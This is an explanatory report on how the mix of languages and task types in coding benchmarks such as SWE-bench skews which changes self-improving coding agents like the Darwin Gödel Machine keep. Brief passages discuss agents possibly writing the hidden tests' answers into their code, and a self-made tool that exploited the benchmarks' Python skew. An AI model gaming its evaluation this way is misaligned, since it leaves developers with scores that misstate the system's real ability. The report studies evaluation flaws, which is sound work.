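# How the mix of evaluation tasks biases self-improving coding systems

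## Self-improving coding systems and the tasks they are scored on

A self-improving coding system is a program that writes software and also changes its own tools, instructions, code or language model weights. Most such systems make a change, run the changed version on a set of programming tasks, and build on the changes that raise the score. A task set that consists mostly of one kind of work therefore favours changes that improve the system at that kind of work.

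Suppose a developer scores such a system on 100 tasks. Ninety are small fixes to a single Python file, and ten are changes across several files of a project in TypeScript, a typed variant of JavaScript. The system solves 45 of the Python tasks and 4 of the TypeScript tasks. It then replaces its general file editor with one that parses a file as Python, replaces a single function and finishes. The system now solves 54 of the Python tasks. But the new editor cannot parse TypeScript, and the system now tends to stop after changing one file of several, so it solves only 1 of the TypeScript tasks. Its total rises from 49 to 55, so it keeps the change. For a developer whose work is half Python fixes and half TypeScript projects, the success rate has dropped from 45% to 35%.

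Those numbers are invented, but one published system made a similar change. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system that edited its own code over 15 rounds. In the ninth round it wrote a tool that uses the syntax tree, the structure a parser extracts from source code, to find where a program defines a given name. The system's score on a benchmark for that task rose from 0.33 to 0.40. The paper notes that the tool may have been exploiting the fact that the benchmarks were mostly in Python. Nothing suggests that the tool did harm, but every repository in the benchmarks was a Python repository, so the run gave no evidence about what the tool would do in another language.

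AI laboratories now use coding agents to build AI systems, which makes misleading scores more harmful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

### Coding agents and repository tasks

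A language model on its own only produces text. To work on software, it needs a scaffold, which is the surrounding code (tools, prompts and control flow) that runs its commands, returns the output and determines what happens next. A model with its scaffold is a coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) defines a coding agent in nearly the same way, as a code repository that runs on frozen models (models whose weights stay fixed) and can read, write and execute code. The paper's starting agent had two tools, a command shell and an editor that could only display a file or overwrite all of it.

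*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, cites a comparison of 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code. The agent's quality fluctuated from release to release although the underlying model stayed the same. A system that edits only its scaffold can therefore gain or lose real ability.

Most systems in this field practise on repository tasks. SWE-bench, the best-known collection, takes its tasks from real issues on the code-hosting site GitHub and the changes developers made to resolve them. An issue is a bug report or feature request written in ordinary language. The agent receives the issue and a snapshot of the project's code from before the fix, and edits the files. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. If they pass, the task counts as resolved. The agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

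The reference patch is the developers' own fix. An agent does not have to reproduce it, since a different edit can pass the same tests. One can use the number of files the patch changes and the project's language to sort tasks into task groups, such as single-file Python fixes or multi-file TypeScript features. A resolve rate counts each task once, regardless of group, so a group with ninety tasks has nine times the influence of a group with ten.

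### The improvement loop

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a fairly pure example of the loop. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical coding agent, so DGM instead makes the change and measures the result on a benchmark.

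DGM starts with an archive of one agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring, and then looks at where the parent failed. In the experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnosed the failures, although Zhang and colleagues' main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs. The input to o1 included the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the issue, the parent's patch, the hidden tests and the test results.

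From this, o1 proposes one change to the agent and writes it up as a GitHub issue, as though a user had requested a feature. The parent handles the issue like any other coding task, except that the repository is its own source code. The edited copy is a new agent. DGM scores it on ten benchmark tasks at first, adding more if the results justify the expense, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code. A mediocre score doesn't keep an agent out of the archive, but it makes the agent less likely to become a parent. An 80-round run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

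Every self-improving coding system needs an acceptance rule, which uses scores to decide whether to keep a changed agent, discard it or build on it. DGM keeps almost any working agent and selects mainly when it chooses parents for new agents. The system of Robeyns and colleagues also keeps an archive but always builds on the best version so far. Both systems base these decisions on a score that already depends on the mix of tasks.

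The agents cannot change the benchmark or the rule for picking parents. Both are fixed before the first round, so a lopsided set of tasks stays lopsided to the end. DGM has one safeguard: the prompt for o1 asks for improvements that would help in any repository and warns against tools that work only in one framework. This probably prevents the crudest specialisation. It is a weak defence against a skew in language, though, because it gives o1 no information about what goes wrong in, for example, a TypeScript build. o1 can reason only from the failures it is shown, and in the SWE-bench run the first 60 tasks all came from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx.

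Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DGM's design depends on the assumption that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability, and that better coding ability makes the agent better at modifying itself. The second part is easy to believe for a Python benchmark, because DGM's own code is in Python and fixing Python repositories is similar to modifying itself. But because of this overlap, an agent could get steadily better at both the benchmark and rewriting itself without improving in other languages, such as on a large TypeScript project.

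### Where a system stores its changes

DGM stores its improvements in scaffold code. Other systems leave the scaffold unchanged and add to a store of reusable memory or skills. SWE-Exp, one of the methods that Zhou and colleagues survey, distils past repair attempts, successful and failed, into a bank of experience that the agent consults on later issues. CODESKILL turns records of past work into written procedures. Others change the model's weights. Agent-RLVR, for example, uses unit test results to sort successful attempts from failed ones, then trains the model on them.

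In the survey, 51 of the 108 methods mainly change memory, skills, tools or the context that the agent sees. Another 43, including DGM, change the architecture, and 14 change the weights. The survey groups new tools with memory and skills, but this report counts them as part of the scaffold. Where a skewed lesson is stored affects how far it spreads. A memory about Python imports influences the tasks for which the agent retrieves it, and a developer can delete it. A new rule about when to stop editing influences every task. A change in the weights may influence anything, and restoring an earlier copy of the model removes the good changes along with the bad.

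### Three roles for one benchmark

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three uses of a benchmark in such a system. Its tasks can supply the experience from which the system constructs changes, the scores used to choose among those changes, and the final figure that researchers report. One set of tasks often serves all three purposes, though it doesn't have to. In DGM's main experiment, SWE-bench tasks supplied the failure logs, determined an agent's odds of becoming a parent, and yielded the headline result, although Zhang and colleagues also ran separate tests on other benchmarks and other models.

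The search set contains the tasks that give the system experience or are used to choose among changes to it. A held-out set contains tasks used only to test the finished system.

The effect of a skewed mix depends on how the tasks are used. If the tasks that supply experience include no TypeScript, the diagnosis will cover no TypeScript failures, and the system is unlikely to propose fixes for them. If the tasks used to choose among changes are skewed, a harmful change can survive because the tasks it harms count little toward the score, as in the example of the 55 points. A skewed final test doesn't affect the system, but it misleads people who read the result. This last error is the easiest to fix because it only requires a new test of the finished agent, while the other two may require a new search.

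These roles matter because few systems use any other evidence. Zhou and colleagues count 99 of 108 methods that use the outcomes of running code, such as test results, to construct or select their changes, and five that use the judgment of human developers. A weakness that no task in the search set tests will usually go unrecorded, even if, for example, TypeScript programmers complain about it.

### Composition bias and other faults

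Composition bias is the error that arises when the mix of tasks in an evaluation set differs from the mix of work that the system is meant to do. The shares of the task groups in that intended work are the target mix. For a given change to an agent, the size of the error is a short sum. Let *s* be a group's share of the evaluation set, *t* its share of the target mix, and *d* the change in the agent's resolve rate on that group. The score moves by the sum of *s* × *d* over all groups, while the gain that the developer cares about is the sum of *t* × *d*. The difference between the two is

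composition bias = sum over groups of (*s* − *t*) × *d*

In the opening example, the Python group has *s* = 0.9 and *d* = +10 points, and the TypeScript group has *s* = 0.1 and *d* = −30 points. The measured gain is 9 − 3 = 6 points. With a target mix of half and half, the true effect is 5 − 15 = −10 points, so the bias is 16 points. The formula also shows that a skewed set does not bias the measurement if a change helps every group equally, because the shares cancel out. Whether self-made improvements do help every group equally is an empirical question, and much of the dispute over Python-heavy benchmarks depends on the answer.

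Coding benchmarks have other well-known faults, and their effects are easy to confuse. A model may have seen the solutions during training, since the issues and their fixes are public. Zhou and colleagues cite SWE-rebench, which tests models on freshly collected tasks. Its results suggest that contamination has inflated some scores on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked portion of SWE-bench. A separate problem is that weak tests let bad patches through. The survey cites a study of 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks, in which 170 patches passed the functional checks even though they left out protections, fixed the problem inadequately or introduced new vulnerabilities.

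A system can also fit itself to individual tasks. DGM gives o1 the hidden tests, so in principle an agent could end up with the answers written into its code. Zhang and colleagues checked logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this. Another study from the survey is less reassuring. It gave automatic scaffold search and simpler methods equal budgets on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The evolved scaffolds did not consistently beat the simpler methods, and their gains carried over to held-out tasks only to a limited degree.

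Composition bias can remain after a team has dealt with all of these problems. A benchmark could consist of issues that developers filed last month, too recent for any model's training data, with thorough tests and a held-out set drawn at random from the same pool. If the pool is 90% Python, the held-out set will be about 90% Python as well, so it will confirm the six-point gain from the example. Every result is correct, but the average still gives Python too much weight, because fresh tasks and better tests don't change each group's share of the benchmark. Likewise, a perfectly balanced benchmark can be full of leaked solutions.

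In practice these faults are hard to separate, because leakage probably differs between groups of tasks. Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that SWE-bench was in the training data of the models they used, and less likely that Polyglot, a smaller benchmark with tasks in several languages, was. If an agent does better on Python tasks than on others, part of the difference may come from a search that favoured Python and part from a model that has memorized the Python answers. The two scores alone cannot separate these causes. Comparing each group's score before and after the search helps, because the model is frozen and has memorized the same material at both points. However, a better scaffold may also make it easier for the model to use what it has memorized.

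## Which languages and task types the evaluation sets contain

The size of composition bias depends on each task group's share of the evaluation set. The task lists of the best-known coding benchmarks are public, so anyone can count these shares. But self-improving systems often run on a much smaller selection of tasks, and its mix can be quite different from the full benchmark's.

### The main benchmarks

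SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 tasks from the web framework Django, 386 from the algebra library SymPy and 229 from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Those three projects supply 64% of the tasks, with 37% from Django alone. The average reference patch changes 1.7 files and 32.8 lines, according to *AIOS* (2024), a paper on infrastructure for agents.

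| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Repositories | Reference patch | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Python | 12 | 1.7 files and 32.8 lines on average | GitHub issues |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | Python | 11 | Always 1 file | Self-contained bug fixes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Python | 12 | About 13 lines on average | 87% bug fixes, 9% features, 4% refactoring |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 (731 public) | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript in the public part | 41 (11 public) | 4.1 files and 107.4 lines on average | Bug fixes, features, optimization, security |
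| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C, C++ | – | – | GitHub issues |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust | 42 | – | GitHub issues |
| Aider Polyglot | 225 | C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python, Rust | None (practice exercises) | Mostly 1 file | Writing a solution from scratch |

SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. It includes only tasks whose issue has at least 40 words and whose reference patch edits a single existing file in at most three hunks (separate blocks of changed lines). The SWE-bench team describes Lite as preserving the distribution and difficulty of the original. That may be true of the repositories, since 11 of the 12 remain, but it cannot be true of the number of files edited per task. The team recommends Lite to anyone short of computing power, which includes most people who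 need to score dozens of versions of an agent.

SWE-bench Verified has no such rule, but its tasks are small too. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Django accounts for nearly half of the 500 tasks and the five largest repositories for over 80%. The people who checked the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, 15 minutes to an hour for 52%, and one to four hours for 8%. Reference patches in these groups change an average of 5, 14, and 50 lines, respectively. The average weighted by group size is about 13 lines per patch, excluding the three longest tasks.

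Brand and Denain measure patches in lines and functions rather than files. They cite an Amazon analysis in which the average patch changes 1.87 functions. Edits this short usually fit in one file, so single-file tasks probably make up most of Verified. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) counted 161 tasks in Verified that need a change of only one or two lines. Half of the issues in Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and some concern the move from Python 2 to Python 3.

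Deng and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, built SWE-bench Pro partly in response to this. They left out tasks that needed edits of ten lines or fewer and took no more than 100 tasks from any repository. The 1,865 tasks are split into a public set of 731, a private held-out set of 858, and a commercial set of 276 from start-ups' code. Outside researchers can use only the public set to improve an agent. *ContextWeaver* (2026), a paper on agent memory, counts 642 tasks in the public release, of which 237, or 37%, are in Python. Even if all 89 tasks missing from that count were in Python, its share of the public set would be 45%.

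SWE-bench Pro contains no one-line fixes, so a system that improves itself only on Pro gets no information about them, although developers need them too. The public set also has no Java, Rust or C++ repositories.

Two of the multilingual benchmarks contain no Python. Multi-SWE-bench covers seven other languages, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific agent model, lists all nine. Either benchmark could serve as a held-out test for an agent that has practised only on Python. SWE-PolyBench does include Python, along with Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

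A benchmark can cover many languages without testing much multi-file work. Five of Polyglot's six languages are not Python, but Zhang and colleagues describe its tasks as mainly writing a solution from scratch in a single file. SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, has many large Python tasks, and *ContextWeaver* used 30 of them whose reference patches touch at least four files or 150 lines.

Separate counts of tasks by language and by number of files can hide gaps, so one also has to count the combinations. For example, a set with 50 multi-file Python tasks and 50 single-file TypeScript tasks looks balanced in a summary, because half of the tasks are in TypeScript and half involve several files. But it contains no multi-file TypeScript tasks, so an agent could get worse at them without its score falling.

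### The continued use of Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped using the benchmark, which it had published in August 2024. OpenAI said that contamination was increasing and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The research organisation Epoch AI still runs Verified, but now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

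These complaints are about leaked solutions and faulty tasks, but acting on them also changes the mix of languages. A researcher who follows OpenAI's advice and switches from Verified to Pro goes from a Python-only set to one where most tasks use other languages.

So far, few published results on self-improvement reflect such a move. Zhou and colleagues list 27 representative methods and give one main result for each. Thirteen are on SWE-bench Verified, six are on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions that a model has to complete, and one is on APPS, a larger collection of Python programming problems. At least 20 of the 27 results (74%) are therefore on Python tasks alone.

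The true number may be higher. Four more results are on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. The survey lists C++, Python, Java and other languages for this benchmark, but not which of them each method used. The remaining three results are on PATCHEVAL, EvoR-bench and Terminal-Bench 2. None of the 27 is on SWE-bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench, SWE-bench Multilingual or SWE-PolyBench.

This count includes only one result per method, though some methods have others. For example, the survey lists DGM's SWE-bench score, but Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM on Polyglot. Many of the 27 methods also appeared before OpenAI's announcement, so their developers could not have taken it into account. The count describes the evidence accumulated since 2023, and newer work may look different.

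Zhou and colleagues' catalogue includes 19 benchmarks of repository tasks, and at least ten contain tasks in languages other than Python, so a shortage of alternatives doesn't explain the pattern. A more likely reason is that researchers want to compare a new system with earlier ones, which they can do only on the same tasks. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) still test their agents on 50 tasks from Verified, and they say they chose those 50 because DGM had used them.

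### The smaller sets that steer the search

The mix of tasks a system runs during its search matters more than the mix in the full benchmark. DGM's run on SWE-bench scored agents in three stages. The first ten tasks were all from Django. Agents that could still edit code went on to another 50, with 25 from Django and 25 from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. An agent that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the two best in the archive then attempted 140 more.

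Zhang and colleagues print the full lists, so readers can check the totals easily. The table also includes the set that Ren and colleagues used for their search experiments, sorted by each repository's main language.

| Search set | Tasks | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench, first two stages | 60 | 35 Django, 25 Sphinx |
| DGM on SWE-bench, all three stages | 200 | 153 Django, 25 Sphinx, 22 Astropy |
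| DGM on Polyglot, second stage | 50 | 11 Java, 10 Python, 9 Rust, 8 Go, 8 JavaScript, 4 C++ |
| DGM and a related system on SWE-bench Pro | 60 | 25 TypeScript, 15 Go, 15 Python, 5 JavaScript |

Django accounts for 77% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with nearly half of SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Nine of Verified's 12 repositories are missing, including SymPy, scikit-learn and Matplotlib, which are among its five largest. The third stage, which expanded the sample from 60 tasks to 200, was meant to give a more accurate score. The larger sample reduces random error, but it also raised Django's share from 58% to 77%.

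In the printed list, the 140 extra tasks start with Astropy, an astronomy library, and continue through Django in order of task identifier. The only gaps near the start are tasks that the first two stages had already used. Someone seems to have taken tasks from the top of an alphabetical list and reached the number needed before getting past the letter D.

The 50 tasks of the second stage come from SWE-bench-verified-mini, a reduced version of Verified that Zhang and colleagues describe as designed to be representative. The paper *SWE-Replay* (2026) reports that the mini version has approximately the same distribution of difficulty, performance and test pass rates as Verified, but the mini version contains only two of Verified's 12 repositories.

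A large project such as Django has easy, medium and hard issues, so a subset of 50 tasks can match the spread of difficulty in the full set even if it is chosen without regard to which projects the tasks come from. An ordinary agent's score on that subset may be a good guide to its score on all 500 tasks. The subset is less reliable for an agent that has been rewriting itself in response to Django and Sphinx failures, because a tool that helps with Django's test runner will raise the subset score without helping with SymPy at all.

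For its Polyglot run, DGM used a random sample in the second stage, and the languages were fairly evenly represented apart from C++. The sample has no TypeScript because Polyglot has none. Its 50 tasks cover only 38 different exercises, counted by name, because Polyglot takes its problems from Exercism, a website that offers the same practice exercises in many languages. For example, the sample includes the exercise "wordy" in Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust.

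Ren and colleagues ran DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) on a search set that wasn't dominated by Python, made up of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. HGM chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. Ren and colleagues' own system, ELITE, doesn't use task scores to choose its changes, so they used the same tasks only to measure its results.

Only a quarter of these tasks are in Python, and 42% are in TypeScript. Classifying tasks by the files each patch edits might move some between TypeScript and JavaScript, since many projects contain both. The tasks are spread less evenly across repositories than across languages. Tutanota, an encrypted email program, supplies 15 of the 25 TypeScript tasks, and qutebrowser, a web browser, supplies nine of the 15 Python tasks.

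Deng and colleagues limited each repository to 100 tasks so that no project could dominate. Under that limit, no project could exceed 14% of the public set, yet Tutanota makes up 25% of the smaller one. A cap on the full benchmark does not limit a project's share of a sample drawn from it, so the sample needs its own cap.

None of these sets would be ideal for the developer in the opening example, whose work is half Python fixes and half TypeScript projects. DGM's two search sets contain no TypeScript. Ren and colleagues' set contains a good amount of TypeScript, but most of it comes from one email program, and SWE-bench Pro's rule against small edits excludes the simplest Python fixes.

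### How the skew arises

The benchmarks' skew toward small Django fixes was unintended. It comes from a series of individually sensible choices, beginning with which repositories to use. According to *AIOS*, SWE-bench's creators started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that resolved an issue and contributed tests, then narrowed these to cases where the project installed successfully and the change made a failing test pass. About 2.5% of the pull requests remained. The choice of repositories had already excluded other languages, so changing the filters could not have added them.

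Adding repositories in other languages takes work because a benchmark has to install, run and test each project automatically. Deng and colleagues paid professional engineers to write the environments for SWE-bench Pro by hand. The engineers packaged each project with its system libraries, build tools and dependencies, then revised the package until the project's tests ran. The Python tasks run in virtual environments, the JavaScript and TypeScript tasks need Node.js and a package manager, and the Go tasks need their own setup. A team with working Python tools will usually find it easier to add another Python project than a first TypeScript one.

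Even a finished benchmark loses tasks in this way. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. Deng and colleagues also ran the tests for each reference patch several times and dropped any task whose tests did not pass consistently. Fair scoring requires this filter, but it probably removes a disproportionate share of tasks involving networks or user interfaces, where tests are more likely to fail at random.

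The requirement for tests affects the type and size of the tasks too. Brand and Denain point out that selecting merged pull requests that also change the test suite strongly favours small, isolated bugs. Refactoring is at a particular disadvantage because it reorganises code without changing what the code does, so there is often no test that fails before the change and passes after it. This may be why refactoring makes up only 4% of Verified.

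Tests for a new feature often have to call a new function by name, but an issue written in ordinary language may not mention that name. An agent can then write a correct function and fail the test because it chose another name. SWE-bench Pro avoids this by giving the agent the class and function names that the tests use. Without such a specification, benchmark designers have to accept some unfair failures or remove the tasks, which lowers the share of new-feature tasks.

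For Verified, three people reviewed each candidate task to judge whether the issue was clear, the tests were appropriate, and the task was solvable. According to Brand and Denain, more than two-thirds of the candidates failed. The review made the benchmark fairer, but it also removed loosely scoped issues, which an engineer who knew the project might have been able to handle. Django's share is higher in Verified than in the original SWE-bench, although the review criteria did not concern the choice of repository.

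Newer collections can also lean toward small changes. *ContextWeaver* found that 216 of the 860 tasks on the leaderboard of SWE-rebench, the set of freshly collected tasks, had a reference patch that touched at least three files or 100 lines. That is about a quarter of the tasks, and the threshold is well below the average patch in SWE-bench Pro. Pro's averages are larger because Deng and colleagues excluded small edits and rewrote the task descriptions by hand. For the public and held-out sets, they also accepted only projects with strong copyleft licences, in the hope that AI companies would avoid training on such code. That rule excludes the many projects with permissive licences, whatever their language.

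Developers then shrink the set further to save on storage and running costs. According to *SWE-Replay*, the mini version of Verified takes up 5 gigabytes instead of 130. It has a tenth of the tasks but needs only about a twenty-sixth of the space. The rest of the saving presumably comes from the choice of repositories, since tasks from the same project can share much of their installed software. If so, developers who want to save disk space have a reason to take their tasks from fewer projects.

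Running the tasks is expensive. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University for the 50-task set of the same name, lists a run with OpenAI's o3 model that cost $585.71 and solved none of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $350. At that rate, evaluating one agent on all 500 tasks of Verified would cost about $2,900, and evaluating the 80 agents of a full DGM run would cost more than $230,000, about ten times what the actual run cost.

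The same number of Polyglot tasks cost $5 per agent. The difference is partly because the Polyglot evaluations used the cheaper o3-mini, and partly because short exercises require less reading and fewer steps than issues in a large repository. A researcher with a small budget can afford to cover many languages if the tasks are single-file exercises. Repository tasks in several languages, with patches across several files, are the most expensive to build and probably to run.

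## How the mix of tasks decides which changes are kept

Most self-improving coding systems reduce an agent's results to a single number, the share of tasks it resolved. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, for example, define the quantity their search should maximise as the plain average of successes over all tasks. That definition doesn't mention languages or numbers of files, but it still gives every task group a weight. If 6 of 60 tasks belong to a group, the group's resolve rate makes up a tenth of the score. With w_g for a group's share of the search set and s_g for its resolve rate, the score is

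J = Σ w_g s_g

where the sum runs over all the groups. (The formula for composition bias used *s* for the share. From here on it stands for the resolve rate.) If a change to the agent moves each group's resolve rate by Δ_g, the score moves by

ΔJ = Σ w_g Δ_g

A hypothetical search set has 54 one-file Python tasks and 6 multi-file TypeScript tasks, and an agent resolves half of each group. Change A raises its resolve rate on Python by 5 points. Change B raises its rate on TypeScript by 30 points. Change C raises the Python rate by 5 points but lowers the TypeScript rate by 30 points, much like the Python-only file editor in the opening example.

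| Change | Python | TypeScript | Gain in score on the 54/6 set | Gain under an even target mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | 0 | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| B | 0 | +30 | +3.0 | +15.0 |
| C | +5 | −30 | +1.5 | −12.5 |

All three changes raise the score, so a system that keeps every improvement keeps all three. But C is a loss of 12.5 points for a developer whose work is half Python fixes and half TypeScript projects. The score also ranks A above B, although B is worth six times as much as A to this developer.

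On this set, a one-point gain on Python raises the overall score as much as a nine-point gain on TypeScript. C loses six points on TypeScript for every point it gains on Python, so it still raises the overall score. It would lower the score if TypeScript made up more than a seventh of the set. Replacing three of the Python tasks with TypeScript tasks would be enough to make C's net effect slightly negative.

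### Noise in a 60-task score

The gains in the table are averages over many runs, but a search usually has one noisy score for each agent. For an agent that resolves about half of its tasks, the standard error of a 60-task score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 9 points, which is three times the 3-point gain from Change B.

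If we ignore ties, a rule that keeps any agent scoring higher than its parent would therefore keep B about 63% of the time and C about 57% of the time. It would distinguish them only slightly better than chance. The search would have to run each agent on about 2,200 tasks for a 3-point gain to be twice its standard error. This would cost about $13,000 per agent at the price Zhang and colleagues estimated for SWE-bench.

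When both resolve rates are near 50%, every task adds the same variance, so the 54 Python tasks supply 90% of the noise in the total. A few lucky or unlucky Python results can therefore hide a change on the six TypeScript tasks. On those six tasks alone, B gains 30 points, with a standard error of 29. This is still weak evidence, but the ratio of gain to standard error is about three times what it is for all 60 tasks.

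The 9-point figure assumes that the two agents attempted different random tasks. If both attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard task lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. The difference then depends only on the tasks that one agent resolves and the other does not. When the scores are close, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(*d*/60), where *d* is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree. Two unrelated agents that each resolve 50% of tasks disagree on half of them, so the standard error is again 9 points. A parent and a lightly edited child might disagree on 20% of tasks, which gives a standard error of 5.8 points, or on 10%, which gives 4.1 points.

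DGM gets some of this benefit automatically, because agents at the same stage of testing attempt the same list of tasks. But pairing cannot remove the model's own randomness. Zhang and colleagues ran all of their models at temperature 1.0, at which output varies between runs, so even two identical agents would get different results on some tasks. Even with pairing, B would be less than one standard error in size if parent and child got different results on a tenth of the tasks.

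Darzi, Balija and He (2026) show in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* how much work it can take to establish a difference of this size. They compared methods of choosing edits by running each search twelve times and pairing the results by run. On 100 held-out tasks from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, their method with GPT-4o beat a simpler variant by 2.83 points (95% interval 0.65 to 5.01). It beat a version of HGM's selection rule by 1.92 points (95% interval −0.87 to 4.70). Each search used 8,496 task evaluations. The intervals include random variation in both the searches and the final test, so comparing two fixed agents would take less work. Even so, a search normally has to judge a change like B from one pass over a few dozen tasks.

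More precise measurement would not fix the problem with the weights. With no noise, the 54/6 set gives C a gain of exactly 1.5 points, so the rule that kept C 57% of the time would keep it every time.

### The failure that prompts a change

The mix of tasks also affects which changes are proposed. In DGM, o1 diagnoses the parent's weaknesses from the log of a single failed attempt. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), each self-modification in systems like this usually depends on one agent's attempt at one task, typically a recent failure.

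o1 therefore gets no summary that would reveal a low resolve rate on TypeScript. It gets a single failure, most likely from whichever group has the most failures. If the system picks the failed task at random, a group's chance of supplying it is proportional to w_g(1 − s_g), its share of the tasks times its failure rate. In the 54/6 set, with both groups half solved, 27 of the 30 failures are in Python. Nine proposals out of ten would start from a Python log, and there is about a one-in-three chance that ten proposals in a row would include no TypeScript failure.

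The archive may already contain an agent that handles the neglected group well, but this doesn't help much if the proposer never looks at it. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) notes that existing systems draw their evidence from the selected parent, or from a small group of parents, and do not compare the whole population. In one population, the agents together solved nine more of the 60 tasks than the best single agent did. Some of the skills that agent lacked were therefore already in the population, but they were spread over agents that no single diagnosis would cover.

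For the Polyglot run, Zhang and colleagues added a line to the prompt to tell o1 that the agent has to handle C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. A single log cannot contain this information about the intended work, and having it may discourage o1 from proposing a tool that parses only Python.

### The choice of parents

Because DGM keeps almost every working agent, the score matters mainly when the system picks parents. Zhang and colleagues give every agent the weight

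1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The second favours agents that have had few working children.

Applying changes A, B and C separately to the constructed agent, which starts at 50%, gives three new agents with no children. On the 54/6 set, their weights are 0.61, 0.57 and 0.54. The agent with change C has lost most of its ability on TypeScript, but it becomes a parent 94% as often as the agent with change B. On a set with equal numbers of Python and TypeScript tasks, the same formula would give the same agents weights of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.22, and C's agent would become a parent only 27% as often as B's.

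The second factor often outweighs such differences. Once A's agent has one working child, its weight falls to 0.31, and both B's and C's agents are then more likely to be chosen. DGM therefore gives an agent a fair chance to have descendants whether it has improved or become worse on a rare group of tasks.

The mix of tasks has more influence when the selection rule is stricter. Robeyns and colleagues' system always builds on the best version so far, which here would be the agent with change A. The agent with change B would stay in the archive, but no new agents would be built from it, and its improvement would be lost unless the system found it again. Zhang and colleagues tested a greedy version of DGM that always chose the top scorer. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the normal version. They did not break these results down by task group,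 so the experiment shows only that lower-scoring agents can be useful ancestors. But continuing to build on such agents also makes a change like B less likely to be lost.

In HGM, Wang and colleagues instead estimate a lineage's promise from the pooled success rate of an agent and all its descendants. The search then draws a random value for each agent from a distribution around this rate and expands the agent with the highest draw. Pooling reduces noise. With 600 results instead of 60, the standard error of a rate near 50% falls from 6.5 points to 2. But pooling doesn't change how much each language counts. If one result in ten comes from a TypeScript task, TypeScript makes up a tenth of the pooled rate, just as it would in a single agent's score. A lineage that has become worse at TypeScript but better at Python will still look good, and the larger sample will make the search more certain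 to favor it.

### What a short first test leaves out

Running every agent on every task takes a lot of compute, so many systems begin with a short test and continue only with promising agents. DGM's first ten tasks check whether a new agent can still edit code. DGM permanently discards agents only at this stage, and in the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of new agents had working editing functions. All ten tasks were Django issues, so an agent whose editor failed only on TypeScript files would have passed.

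The 40% threshold in that run applied only after 60 tasks. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter test for Polyglot, where an agent had to solve more than 40% of the first ten tasks, or at least five, before it could attempt the other 50. The ten included one Java task and one C++ task, so mastering Java could help an agent solve at most one more of them.

The problem is worse for a group that is already rare. If a developer draws ten tasks at random from the 54/6 set, there is a 32% chance that none is in TypeScript and a 42% chance that exactly one is. A developer who fixes the list before the first round, as Zhang and colleagues did, then tests every agent in the search on the same tasks.

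Suppose the draw contains only Python tasks and an agent has to solve at least five of the ten to continue. An agent with change B still solves half of the Python tasks and passes 62% of the time, the same as its parent. An agent with change C solves 55% of them and passes 74% of the time. C is therefore more likely than B to pass the first test, even though C does the most damage to the developer's work and B helps it most. With nine Python tasks and one TypeScript task, B passes 70% of the time and C 66%, so a single TypeScript task is enough to make B more likely to pass than C.

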